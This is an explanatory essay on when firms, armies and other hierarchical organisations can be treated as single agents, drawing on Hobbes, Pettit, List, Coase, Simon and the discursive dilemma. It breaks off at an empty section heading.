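# Collective agency in hierarchical organisations: when a firm or army can be treated as one agent

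## What it means to call an organisation one agent

Collective agency is the capacity of a group of people to hold goals and act on them as one. Philosophers, economists, lawyers and military writers all study it, partly because ordinary speech takes it for granted. Newspapers report that a company wants to enter a market, that an army intends to hold a river, or that a government believes its neighbour is bluffing. People speak this way most readily about a hierarchy, an organisation in which everyone except the person at the top has a superior who may give them instructions. When one person gives the orders, it is easy to see everyone else as that person's instruments.

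People speak of a small workshop, a large company and an army division as single agents, but they may not mean the same thing each time. In a furniture workshop with eight employees, the owner takes the orders, sets the prices and walks the floor every morning. If she decides to stop using oak, nobody is using it the next day. A company listed on a stock exchange might employ forty thousand people in several divisions. Its shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. An army division in wartime has roughly ten to twenty thousand soldiers under a general, with brigade, battalion, company and platoon commanders between the general and a rifleman.

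### What an agent is

An agent is a system that has goals, represents its surroundings, and reliably acts on both across varied circumstances. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), the philosopher Philip Pettit starts with a robot whose single goal is to stand things upright on a table. The robot scans the surface for any glass, cup or bottle lying on its side, rolls over to it, grips it and lifts it, adjusting each movement to the object's size, shape and position. Pettit contrasts this with a sunflower, which dependably keeps its face to the sun but can cope only with changes in the sun's angle. He thinks it implausible to call that agency.

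Variety matters because, if the robot had only ever met one bottle in one spot, a fixed sequence of movements would explain its behaviour just as well as a goal would. The goal starts to be useful as an explanation when someone moves the bottle and the robot still rights it, because an observer can then use the goal to predict what the robot will do in positions nobody has tried. Pettit asks only for reliability in normal circumstances, so the robot may sometimes fail, for example because poor light misleads it about where a bottle is or because it knocks a glass off the edge of the table.

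An agent also has to keep its goal when its inner workings change. If the robot still rights bottles after being fitted with a different gripper, the goal belongs to the way the whole machine works, not to one particular arrangement of parts. This condition is more demanding for groups because their parts are people, who change their minds, fall ill and resign. Pettit requires a group agent to revise its attitudes dependably over changes "in or of its personnel". When a company's sales director leaves and a successor goes after the same contracts for the same reasons, the pursuit of those contracts looks like the company's own, whereas it would have been the sales director's project if it had stopped with the resignation.

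How much variety an agent must cope with is a matter of degree. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), Christian List, who developed the theory of group agency with Pettit, requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the world in line with both. He accepts that even a thermostat can meet these conditions, since it registers the temperature, holds a target and switches the heating on. Pettit's test seems harder for a thermostat to pass, because it copes with only about as much variety as the sunflower does. The same vagueness applies to organisations. A firm may adapt smoothly to a rise in the price of timber but collapse when its largest customer leaves, in which case it is an agent over a narrower range of circumstances than its managers suppose.

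### Markets, bathers and companies

When frost kills a coffee harvest, the price goes up and people drink less coffee, though nobody has ordered rationing. Each buyer and seller responds to the price for their own reasons, and the market is an aggregate, the sum of what they do. Some philosophers have thought that all talk of group attitudes describes aggregates of this kind. List quotes Anthony Quinton, who held in 1975 that to call the industrial working class determined to resist a law is only to say that all or most workers are. List is willing to accept this account of the working class, but he thinks firms, courts and states are different because their members work within a structure.

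Joint action is a case in between, in which several people do one thing together on one occasion without forming a lasting agent. For example, some people on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, but no one can or will attempt the rescue alone. The obvious plan is to form a human chain, which each will join if enough others do. They form the chain and save the child. List's examples are more everyday, such as carrying a piece of furniture downstairs.

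Pettit distinguishes the bathers from a group agent by asking what the group would have done in other circumstances, such as if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been out hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. Nothing about the group itself determines the answer. One could guess what plan such helpful individuals would probably come up with, but that would be a guess about the individuals.

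A listed company has procedures for deciding how to respond to new situations. If steel doubled in price, the purchasing department would report it, the finance staff would redo the forecast, the executives would propose a response, and the board would approve it or send it back. The company has what Pettit calls a plan for making plans. The philosopher Peter French calls roughly the same thing an internal decision structure. So there is a fact, if an imprecise one, about what the company would do, but only in situations its procedures can handle. An army division fits the description too, since much of its training consists of rehearsing responses to unexpected problems, such as finding that a bridge is gone.

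The boundary between people who once did something together and a group agent is not sharp. Suppose the bathers come back the next summer, buy a raft, draw up a rota and agree that the captain of the week decides who swims. Somewhere in that process they become a small group agent, but it would be hard to say exactly when.

In Pettit's view, human groups work by acquiescence, meaning that members knowingly play the part the organisation gives them and accept that others will play theirs. Ant colonies and beehives also act for recognisable ends in changing surroundings, but their members do their parts more or less mechanically. Members of a human group need not like the arrangement. A worker who signs on to avoid starvation acquiesces, and so, presumably, does a conscript. Pettit would not count as a member someone who followed instructions without foreseeing that this contributed to what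 the group does. Acquiescence requires little, so a soldier can accept a place in the division and still do as little as possible once there.

### Heads, authority and tracking

The head of an organisation is the single person at its top from whom all its formal authority comes. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. The workshop owner fits this definition fully. The general commands everyone in the division but takes orders from a higher command, and the board can dismiss the chief executive, so these two fit it more loosely and are heads only of the part of the organisation below them.

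A right to decide is limited from the start. The economist Herbert Simon described authority as something workers grant by letting the boss choose their actions within an "area of acceptance". The joiners will switch from making tables to making chairs when the owner tells them to, but they will probably not paint her house.

The right to decide does not guarantee control either. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is that right, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and tends to lie with whoever has the information. In their example, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Formal authority runs from the owners down to the divisions, but the divisions make many of the actual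 choices.

The idea of subordinates as the head's hands therefore depends on tracking, the degree to which members' behaviour matches what the head intends and changes when that intention changes. The second half of this definition is easy to neglect. Soldiers who hold a ridge because the general wants it held behave the same as soldiers who hold it because leaving the trench looks suicidal, until the general orders a withdrawal or an advance. Their responses to the new order show which of them were tracking the general's intention. The life-raft question also applies to this link between the head and the other members.

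Economists use the word "agent" in a different sense, which can cause confusion here. Aghion and Tirole model a hierarchy as a "principal", who wants something done, and an "agent", who looks into possible projects and carries one out. Their examples of such pairs include a chief executive and a division manager, and a thesis adviser and a student. An agent in this sense is a subordinate, which is the safer word. He is usually of interest because his preferences differ from the principal's: he may prefer the project that helps his career or takes the least effort. In this vocabulary the chief executive is an agent of the shareholders, but that doesn't answer the philosophers' question of whether the company is an agent.

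### Predicting it, crediting it with a mind, holding it responsible

People who treat an organisation as one agent may only be trying to predict what it does. Economic theory has long modelled the firm as a single decision-maker maximising expected profit, and models of the Cold War often treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two rational players, each with goals and with beliefs about the other. One can make such predictions by looking only at what goes into the organisation and what comes out. *Explaining collective agency* (2025) argues that this approach does not give good results, and that accurate interpretation has to use the beliefs and intentions of the members involved as its main evidence.

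A stronger claim is that the organisation really has beliefs, goals or a will beyond those of the people in it. List argues that if social science cannot explain a firm's behaviour without ascribing agency to it, we are at least provisionally justified in believing that it really is an agent. This argument applies only where ascribing agency is indispensable to the explanation, not just a convenient shorthand.

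Responsibility requires more than agency. Many animals pursue goals, but we don't hold them morally responsible for what they do. List counts an entity as fit to be held responsible if it can make judgments about right and wrong and be guided by them, has reasonable access to the information those judgments need, and has the freedom and control to choose. He thinks a well-designed company can meet all three conditions, but he warns against concluding that a company is responsible just because we want someone to blame. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy about safety, yet no individual bore legal responsibility on a scale that seemed to match the harm. That may be a reason to want to prosecute the company, but, as List acknowledges, it doesn't show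 that a company can be guilty. He argues on other grounds that it can.

The three organisations differ in these respects. Anyone who knows what the workshop's owner wants can predict the workshop about as well as any other group, but it is much less clear that the workshop has a mind besides hers. Pettit grants that a body with one all-powerful spokesperson, an arrangement he takes from Thomas Hobbes, might be better described as an individual whom others have empowered. If a table collapses, the customer complains to the owner.

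The listed company is a stronger candidate for a mind of its own, since it can replace its chief executive, its board and eventually every employee and still pursue much the same business. Many legal systems also hold it liable in its own name. Yet predicting its behaviour from a single set of aims can fail, although this worked for the workshop. If division managers propose the projects that suit them and busy executives approve these with little scrutiny, an observer who assumes that the company maximises profit will mispredict some of its investments.

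The enemy's staff officers have good reason to model the army division as one opponent that wants the river crossing, and they need no theory of its mind to plan next week's defence. But if some of its soldiers shoot prisoners, treating the division as one agent is of little use to a criminal court, which needs to know who fired and who gave the order.

Writers hold roughly four views of hierarchical organisations. Some treat the organisation as an extension of its head, and some as an agent in its own right. Others see only a set of people with separate aims. *Groups as fictional agents* (2025) defends a fourth view, that group agency can be a useful fiction while the real agents are individuals. The four views differ on whose aims the organisation pursues, how far its members do what its leaders intend, and who is responsible for the result.

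## The view that the organisation is an extension of its head

The simplest way to treat a hierarchy as one agent is to identify it with the person who runs it. When the furniture workshop stops using oak, the owner makes the decision, has the reasons for it and remembers how badly the last batch split. Her employees carry out the decision. The workshop has goals because she has goals, and it copes with a rise in the price of timber because she does. Nobody has to explain how eight minds combine into one, since she alone decides.

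This view should appeal to anyone who accepts List's test, which lets us treat a group as an agent only where we cannot explain its behaviour otherwise. If the owner's aims and beliefs, together with her employees' readiness to follow instructions, already explain what the workshop does, giving the workshop a mind of its own explains nothing more. But the view still has to explain why other people's acts should count as part of the head's, and how one person's decisions come to direct everyone else's behaviour.

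### Hobbes on how a crowd becomes one person

The classic account of how a crowd can act as one is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Quentin Skinner (2007) points out in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* that its sixteenth chapter, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, has no counterpart in the earlier versions of Hobbes's political theory. Hobbes starts from the word "person", which comes from the Latin for an actor's mask, and uses it for anyone whose words or deeds we treat either as his own or as standing for someone else's. Someone who speaks for himself is a natural person, and an attorney who speaks for a client is an artificial one.

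Hobbes separates the actor, who speaks, from the author, who owns what the actor says. Just as an owner has a right to goods, an author has a right to do some act, and an actor who has the author's licence to do it acts by authority. So a contract that an attorney signs within the terms of the commission binds the client exactly as if the client had signed it, but the client owes nothing if the attorney goes beyond those terms. Anyone who deals with a representative without checking the commission takes that risk, and if the commission turns out to be invented, the contract binds only the impostor.

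Hobbes thinks a crowd, which is naturally many people, becomes one person only when one man or one assembly represents it with the consent of every member individually. He says that "the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented" makes it one. Each member is then the author of whatever the representative does in the name of all. Members can give the representative unlimited authority, or they can limit it and answer only for acts within those limits.

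Suppose eight investors appoint a merchant to trade for them on a voyage. When he buys pepper in Lisbon, all eight have bought pepper, including one who thinks it is a bad investment, because they all agreed to let him trade for them.

This argument seems not to fit the view that the organisation extends its head, because the merchant acts for the investors, whereas in the workshop the employees act for the owner. Hobbes gives the other half of the argument in the next chapter, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*. He says that people who each follow their own judgement get in one another's way, and that even a victorious alliance falls apart once the common enemy has gone. Bees and ants live together without a ruler, but their private good is the same as the common good. People compete for honour, and many of them think they could govern better than their rulers.

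Hobbes's remedy is for everyone to agree with one another to authorise one man or one assembly to use their strength, and to submit their wills and judgements to that ruler's. He calls this "more than Consent, or Concord". The strength they lend the ruler is so great that the terror of it lets him shape what they want to do.

Hobbes also allows an assembly to be the representative and decide by majority vote. The assembly then faces the discursive dilemma, in which the majority's answers to connected questions can contradict each other even though each voter's answers are consistent. Treating the organisation as an extension of a single head has the advantage of avoiding this problem. A head can still be inconsistent, but not as a result of voting.

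### Pettit's single spokesperson

Pettit uses Hobbes's idea to explain how a group can become an agent. The members first establish a single spokesperson and let that person decide, and when necessary revise, the group's purposes and the representations it will work from. The group then divides up the tasks so that its members serve those purposes, guided by those representations.

In the workshop, the owner's purposes might be to sell tables that last and to keep eight people in work. One of her representations might be that oak will keep getting more expensive. A joiner may expect the price to fall, and may tell her so, but when he orders timber for the workshop he acts on her forecast and orders ash.

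The spokesperson need not supervise everyone directly. Pettit allows for hands-on control, where the head applies the rules case by case, and for arm's-length control, where members mostly follow routines while the head watches, ready to step in. The workshop owner mostly uses hands-on control, which would hardly be practical for a general commanding a division.

Pettit also explains why the head's word has special authority. A journalist who writes that the workshop does not make plastic chairs may be wrong, but when the owner says so she is deciding the matter, and her saying it makes it true as long as the others go along with her.

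Pettit does not think much of this model in its own right, partly because few bodies work this way. He also worries that it describes one empowered individual and no group agent at all. The dictator's will exists before the group does and would exist without it, and the group adopts it. By contrast, members who have to argue their way to a consistent position may end up with one that none of them held beforehand.

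Someone who sees the organisation as an extension of its head can accept this warning. A woman operating a crane can lift more than she could before, but we see no need to treat her and the crane together as a new agent. The disagreement with Pettit is then largely about what to call the result, although it would matter a good deal if the owner sold the firm.

Another of Pettit's remarks, that even a group with a single voice acts on attitudes nobody has voiced, is more awkward for the view. Suppose the owner has said that walnut orders go to the front of the queue, and on another occasion that the library's shelves are to be walnut. The joiner starts on the shelves without further instructions. He has concluded that they come first, which she may not have thought of yet. It is still fair to credit the conclusion to her, because it follows from two things she said, but the employees are already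 contributing reasoning as well as labour.

### How wages let one person direct many

Hobbes's ruler relies on fear, while a firm mostly relies on pay. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase asked why firms exist when prices can coordinate what people do. In a market, labour moves to whatever use pays better, but inside a firm a workman changes department "because he is ordered to do so". Coase borrowed a description of firms as "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of unconscious cooperation. He traced that power to an unusual contract, in which the worker agrees, for pay, to follow the entrepreneur's directions within certain limits. The contract states those limits, and the entrepreneur decides the rest later.

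In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) made this precise by comparing two contracts. Under a sales contract, the worker sells one specified task at a price. Under an employment contract, the parties fix a wage and a set of possible tasks, called the worker's "area of acceptance", and the boss picks from that set later, when she knows more.

Suppose the workshop's owner thinks next week's customers are equally likely to want tables or chairs. Her joiner can make tables, which he finds easy, or chairs, which are fiddly, or he can work nights on whatever is selling. The furniture is invented, but the figures come from *Use and Abuse of Authority* (Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt 2012), which used them in a laboratory test of Simon's theory.

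| Task | Cost to the joiner | Revenue in a table week | Revenue in a chair week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make tables | 0 | 160 | 30 |
| Make chairs | 40 | 80 | 200 |
| Work nights | 130 | 190 | 230 |

If the owner has to buy one task in advance, chairs are the best choice. They bring in 140 on average and cost the joiner 40, which leaves 100 for the owner and the joiner to share. Tables would leave 95 and nights 80.

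Now suppose the joiner agrees to make either tables or chairs, whichever she asks for on Monday. She will choose tables in a table week and chairs in a chair week, and either choice leaves the two of them 160 in total. At a wage of 70 she clears 110 on average, compared with 70 if she had bought chairs in advance at the same price. He clears 50 on average, compared with 30.

If the range also includes nights, she will order nights every week, because they bring her an extra 30 and cost her nothing once the wage is fixed. The joiner expects this, so he will not sign for less than 130, and on average only 80 is left to share. The owner is therefore better off with a joiner who has made it clear that he won't work nights.

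Simon argues that employment suits both sides when the boss is unsure what she will want and the worker does not much mind which of a range of tasks he gets. The view that the organisation extends its head holds only within that range, where the worker's actions track the boss's choices. When the owner switches from tables to chairs, so does the joiner. If each of eight hundred employees accepted a similar range, one person could in principle redirect all of them in a morning.

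### Huebner's constraints and the ship's navigation team

Some support for the view comes from Huebner, a philosopher who argues in *Distributing cognition* (2008) that some groups literally have mental states. He denies that we can prove this just by showing that attributing mental states to groups helps us make predictions. His book *Macrocognition* (2013) sets three limits on when we should posit a collective mind, and Olle Blomberg goes through them in his review.

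Under the first constraint, a group has no collective mind if it behaves as it does because someone has organised it to serve the aims of a few powerful or intelligent people. Blomberg takes this to cover cases where those few use the organisation as a tool, so that all its intelligence comes from their deliberation. Treating the organisation as an agent would then add nothing to the explanation. The workshop, or at least an idealised version of it, looks like such a case.

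Huebner's second constraint excludes behaviour that arises from individuals following simple rules, as a traffic jam does. The third excludes groups whose members have the kind of capacity we want to credit to the group, if the group's reasoning is no more sophisticated than theirs. According to Blomberg, it excludes a panel of three judges, because any one of them could do alone the reasoning that the panel does by voting.

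Huebner's example of a group that passes is a navigation team on a US navy ship, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied in the 1980s. Near land, a team of about five had to fix the ship's position every few minutes. Two bearing takers each sighted a landmark through a telescopic instrument, read off its direction and reported it by telephone to a recorder, who wrote it in a log. A plotter beside the recorder drew the two lines of sight on the chart, and the ship was where the lines crossed. Each person's step was trivial, but together the steps amounted to a computation that nobody carried out alone.

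One might object that the plotter, at the end of the chain, represents the ship's position, since he looks at the crossed lines and knows what they mean. Huebner replies that the plotter's reading depends on shared standards for drawing and using charts, so the meaning of the lines does not come from his mind alone. Blomberg partly agrees. He accepts that the lines play a part in the team's workings as well as in the plotter's thoughts, but thinks they represent the ship's position for the team only in the way a forager bee's dance represents a feeding site for the colony. He thinks one would have to look at how the team deals with other agents to show that it grasps the ship's position in the way the plotter does.

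Even this modest conclusion is a problem for the view that the organisation is an extension of its head. The ship has a captain, and presumably the team takes bearings because the captain wants to know where the ship is. So the purpose comes from the captain, as it does in Pettit's recipe. But the representation, which the spokesperson is also supposed to settle, comes from the team. The captain can reject the fix or order another one, but he cannot run the ship on a representation he made himself.

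The general of an army division usually learns where the enemy is from scouts and staff officers. Similarly, in the introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes compares the state to an artificial man whose memory is its counsellors, who are people other than the sovereign. The view that an organisation is an extension of its head therefore seems stronger as a claim about whose aims the organisation serves than about whose beliefs it acts on.

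### Barnard, Hume and a Hobbesian reply

Chester Barnard, who objected to the idea that authority flows down from the head, was himself president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company from 1927 to 1948. His book *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) grew out of eight lectures he gave in Boston in 1937, according to EBSCO's *Barnard Publishes The Functions of the Executive*. Barnard held that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. That person has to understand the order, believe it fits the organisation's purpose, be able to carry it out, and think it compatible with "his personal interest as a whole". If Barnard is right, a joiner carries out the owner's order only after deciding to accept it, and people in the workshop make eight such decisions every morning.

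David Hume had made a similar point about governments in 1741. He observed that the governed always have more force than their rulers, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion". A sultan might drive his harmless subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his guards by their opinion.

In an experiment by Bartling and colleagues, workers' acceptance of authority depended heavily on how bosses used it. Subjects playing bosses could offer either a fixed task or an employment contract. In 98.2 per cent of their employment offers they announced that they would not demand the most burdensome task, although this was not binding. When workers could not recognise a boss from one round to the next, bosses demanded that task anyway in roughly half the cases. Workers became wary, and employment contracts settled at about 40 per cent of the total. When people could recognise one another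 and build a relationship, far fewer bosses abused their position, and employment made up more than 80 per cent of contracts.

These workers could refuse a contract, but once they had signed one, they could not refuse an order. The experiment is therefore evidence about Simon's kind of acceptance, which is given once and in advance, but not much evidence about Barnard's.

That difference in timing matters for a Hobbesian reply. Hobbes requires the consent of every member, just as Simon's boss has only the authority that the worker permits. But in both accounts, people accept a whole range of orders at once, whereas in Barnard's they decide order by order. Barnard softened this by describing a "zone of indifference", within which people follow instructions without weighing them up. If most orders fall inside that zone, the head's decision is usually the only one anybody makes.

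People often accept orders grudgingly, but this doesn't help Barnard's side either. In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, Hobbes recognises states founded on conquest, whose subjects submitted in exchange for their lives, and the acquiescence Pettit describes can also be unwilling.

Hobbes would probably have agreed with Hume's premise. In *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, he wrote that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". A Hobbesian can add that much of this opinion is about what other people will do. A guard who wants to disobey the sultan expects the other guards to stop him, and they expect the same of him. One guard changing his mind makes no difference, so the sultan's will continues to govern them all until enough of them change their minds together, as in a mutiny.

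This reply works better for states and armies than for firms. Hobbes thought that covenants "without the Sword, are but Words", and a modern employer cannot use force to make workers obey. Raith (2021), in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, models a worwho obeys only to keep his job, so the wage has to be high enough to make the job worth keeping, and dismissal is the employer's only sanction. In Britain, employers could also have workers prosecuted for breach of contract until Parliament repealed the master and servant laws in 1875. How far an organisation is an extension of its head may therefore depend on how the head can punish or reward its members.

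Hobbes's argument in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated* settles who owns an act, but a person can own an act without doing it. A soldier who has authorised his general without limit owns the order to hold a ridge even if he runs away. The argument can make an army a single party to a treaty whether or not its soldiers fight. But for the army to be an agent, it has to act reliably on the general's intentions, which depends on how many soldiers follow his orders.

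## The view that the organisation is an agent in its own right

The owner's aims and beliefs explain almost everything that happens in the furniture workshop. A chief executive's aims and beliefs explain less of what a listed company does, because she never hears of most of the decisions her staff make and would have made some of them differently. Several philosophers conclude that such a company is itself an agent, with aims and beliefs that need not be hers or anyone else's. They argue that the way members combine their judgments, without any additional mind, can leave the company with a position that nobody could infer from the members' own.

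### How a vote becomes a company's decision

Peter French gave an early argument for this view in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He held that every corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart, which lays out the posts and levels and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for recognising a corporate decision. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as how many directors must be present for a vote to count. Others come from the company's policy and determine whether a decision fits what the company already stands for.

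French imagined three Gulf Oil executives deciding whether the company will join a uranium cartel. They have many reports, plans and legal opinions from lower levels. The writers may have had private motives, but their colleagues' input has already diluted these. The executives vote to join. Since the company's rules authorise them to decide by voting, French thinks two descriptions of the event are true: three people voted, and Gulf Oil decided to join a cartel. The executives' reasons can also differ from the company's. One executive might want to please a superior, and another might want the meeting to end, but if joining carries out the company's established policy, the company has joined for reasons of its own.

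An organisation chart often does not show how a company decides, since executives may rubber-stamp a division's proposals. French could answer that his rules need only identify whose approval makes a decision the company's, much as a minister's signature makes a regulation valid even if a clerk drafted it. But such rules do not establish that the company is an agent. In Hobbes's account, an attorney's signature counts as the client's, and this does not mean that the two share a mind. An agent needs goals and representations that fit together well enough to guide what it does next, and rules that validate decisions one at a time do not guarantee that.

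### Three managers and a gas valve

Suppose a listed company makes cookers, boilers and heaters, with a manager for each division. The three managers have to decide whether to buy gas valves from a new supplier. They all accept the company's policy of signing a contract if and only if the valve is safe and the price is right. They have read the same file but reached different conclusions.

| Manager | Is the valve safe? | Is the price right? | Sign? |
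|---|---|---|---|
| Cookers | yes | no | no |
| Boilers | no | yes | no |
| Heaters | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each manager's views are consistent. But if the company adopts the majority's view on every question, it holds that the valve is safe, that the price is right, that it should sign if both are true, and that it should not sign. The purchasing staff cannot act on all of these views because they contradict each other.

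This is the discursive dilemma, which grew out of a puzzle about courts. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) borrows a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which three judges must hold a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The judges' votes fall into the same pattern as the managers'.

Majority votes on the premises can support a conclusion that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. If three employees each reject a different one of these claims and accept the other two, every claim wins by two votes to one, although all three oppose the sacrifice.

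The managers would probably notice the clash, since they answer all the questions at one meeting. Organisations more often face connected questions months apart. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to vote on cutting other spending, with the earlier votes already on record. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit argues that any group that avows purposes will run into the dilemma, and that it is bound to respond by imposing reason on its judgments as a whole, since having rational members is not enough.

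### What List and Pettit proved

List and Pettit's theorem shows that a large family of rules for turning members' judgments into a group's must fail, not just majority voting. The theorem covers any procedure that takes each member's yes-or-no judgments on a list of connected claims and produces a set of judgments for the group. The group must have at least two members, and the list must contain at least two separate claims, such as "the valve is safe" and "the price is right", along with the claim that both are true and the claim that they are not both true.

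List and Pettit assume that each member's judgments on a list of claims are rational in three respects, and they ask whether the group's judgments can be too. Completeness means accepting, for every claim on the list, either the claim or its denial. Consistency means never accepting both a claim and its denial. Deductive closure means accepting every claim on the list that follows from others one accepts, so a person who accepts that the valve is safe and that the price is right must also accept that both are true.

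They then impose three conditions on the procedure. Universal domain requires it to work for every combination of judgments that rational members might hold. Anonymity requires it to ignore who holds which judgments, so the result would be the same if the boilers manager and the heaters manager swapped opinions. Systematicity, which they admit is demanding, requires it to treat all claims alike. If exactly the same people accept two claims, the group must accept both or neither, and the way members' judgments determine the group's must not change from one occasion to the next. List and Pettit prove that no procedure meeting all three conditions can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

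The example of the three managers shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the company accepts a claim can depend only on how many managers accept it. Two managers accept that the valve is safe, two accept that the price is right, and two accept that these claims are not both true. The company must therefore accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that the valve is safe and the price is right. It must then accept that the valve is safe, which contradicts its accepting none of the three.

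Adding managers in pairs, one who accepts every claim and one who rejects every claim, extends the proof to five or seven managers because the three counts stay equal. With an even number, half can accept that both claims are true while the other half deny it. The company must then accept both this joint claim and its denial, or neither.

This argument applies to a two-thirds rule and to unanimity as well as to a bare majority. A unanimity rule never leads to contradiction, but it leaves the group with no view on anything its members disagree about. List and Pettit think such a group could rarely get anything done.

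The theorem shows that a group's majority judgments can be inconsistent, but not how often this happens. Managers who think alike may vote for years without a contradiction. List and Pettit describe a condition that keeps the judgments of an odd-numbered group consistent: the members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every claim, all who accept it stand to one side of all who reject it. Majority voting then reproduces the judgments of the member in the middle, so the company's outlook would be that of one person, though nobody appointed that person.

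### Letting one person decide

Giving one person the whole decision avoids the theorem by dropping its anonymity condition. If the chief executive's judgments are the company's, then the company is as consistent as she is, whatever her managers think. Later theorems show that, under various sets of conditions, one-person rule is the only procedure that decides claim by claim and always produces consistent and complete judgments. An organisation therefore has a reason to put one person at the top even if that person is no wiser or quicker than the others.

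When the chief executive decides alone, the company makes less use of what its other members know, and its decisions can be much less accurate as a result. Suppose, for illustration, that the chief executive and each of the three managers answer questions about the valve and the price correctly 80 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The chief executive will get both right 64 per cent of the time. A majority of the managers will get each one right almost 90 per cent of the time, and both right about 80 per cent of the time. If the company instead leaves the valve to a safety engineer and the price to a professional buyer, each of whom is right 95 per cent of the time, it will get both right about 90 per cent of the time.

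The advantage shrinks if the managers all rely on the same test report, because then they will tend to make the same mistakes. A sensible chief executive asks her managers before deciding. But if she follows the majority of the three on each question, her own judgment no longer affects the decision. If she overrules them whenever she disagrees, she is back to 64 per cent.

List and Pettit suggest a milder arrangement, in which one person decides only when the members' votes conflict, and members can appeal. They think many companies work roughly like this, since directors have implicit authority to keep the company from contradicting itself, and shareholders can revolt if the directors misuse it.

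### Voting on the premises, and straw votes

The managers could instead vote only on whether the valve is safe and whether the price is right, and let the policy determine whether the company signs. This premise-based procedure drops systematicity, because it treats the question of signing differently from the other two. The company will always have consistent reasons for what it does. In this case it signs, though two of the three managers think it should not. In the electrocution example it would buy the guard against the wishes of every employee.

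For this to work, members have to agree on which questions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that logic does not settle which ones are. The boilers manager might be more certain that the contract is a bad idea than he is of anything about valves. He could reasonably start from that judgement and conclude that something must be wrong with either the valve or the price.

Members may also vote dishonestly. The cookers manager thinks the valve is safe but the price is too high. If she votes honestly, the company signs. If she claims to doubt the valve's safety, only the heaters manager votes that it is safe, and the contract she opposes falls through. The company then has a false belief about a gas valve on file, which could matter a good deal when someone next consults the records.

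Pettit proposes a straw-vote procedure that leaves open which judgment should give way. Members vote on each question as it comes up and adopt the result for the time being if it fits their earlier votes. If it does not fit, they pick out the smallest set of votes that clash and discuss which one to drop. Having voted that the valve is safe and the price is right, the three managers would see that their vote against signing clashes with those two votes taken together. They could sign, or change their position on the valve or the price. They might also fail to agree, and Pettit accepts that a group that keeps failing may have to dissolve. He allows for variations, such as a committee that checks for clashes, or one that works out the consistent packages and lets the members choose among them.

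However the managers resolve the inconsistency, the company will hold at least one view that a majority of them voted against. Pettit takes this to show that a group has to form its own judgements.

Anyone who knew the managers' votes and the procedure could work out the company's decision, so one might argue that the votes still explain everything. But they would need to know more than whether each manager favoured signing. Suppose the cookers manager rejected both the valve and the price, while the other two voted as before. Two managers would still oppose signing and one would favour it, as in the table. But only the heaters manager would now think the valve safe, so under premise-based voting the company would not sign. Two companies whose managers hold identical views on whether to sign a contract can therefore make opposite decisions.

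List and Pettit think a group's attitudes are autonomous in this sense. Paskalev (2011), in *Leviathans Welcome!*, a review of their book *Group Agency*, notes that they call this autonomy epistemological (about what we can know and explain) and deny that it is ontological (about what exists). He also notes that they elsewhere tell us to include group agents in our inventory of the social world. The valve example supports the claim about explanation. It also shows that the company exists as an extra agent only if being indispensable to an explanation is enough for being real.

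Paskalev likes the theory but wishes it included an analysis of real groups that behave as agents in this sense. His complaint is fair, since a proof that groups could form such attitudes does not show how many companies do.

### What nobody in the company has decided

In a real company, three managers would probably never consider the valve question together. The board might have adopted the policy years ago under a different chair. A committee of engineers finds the valve safe, a buyer finds the price acceptable, and the company issues a contract. Nobody has asked whether the company should buy these valves, all things considered. If the chief executive had looked into it, she might have found the price too high and refused. List and Pettit's book also covers this arrangement, in which different members specialise in different premises.

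In a company like this, the better examples of attitudes that no single person has settled are conclusions that depend on answers from different people, policies that have outlasted whoever wrote them, and compromises between divisions that no manager would have chosen. The company's broad aims are poor examples because a chief executive usually has a strong say in which markets to enter and how fast to grow, even if the board must approve.

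The chief executive can overrule all of this, so someone who sees the company as an extension of its head will count whatever she leaves alone as hers as well. Pettit's arm's-length control, where the head watches and steps in when needed, works in much the same way. This is convincing for decisions she would notice. If the engineers had approved a valve that leaked, she would soon have heard about it and intervened. But thousands of decisions never reach her, and her silence about them is not evidence of what she wants. One test of whether the decision to buy the valves was hers is whether the company would have acted differently had she thought differently, and it would not have, because nobody asked her.

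It also matters how a company resolves conflicts between its groups. A safety committee might insist on a valve that the finance staff have already ruled out as too expensive. If the chief executive always settles such disputes as she sees fit, the company's consistency comes from her, whereas if the two groups have to talk until one gives way, it comes from a procedure.

An army division splits up its questions similarly. One staff officer works out whether a bridge will carry tanks, and another whether the fuel will last. But the general normally draws the conclusion himself, so he misses less of what the division believes about its main task. The workshop owner works out nearly all the answers and draws the conclusions herself.

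### Organisations as social actors

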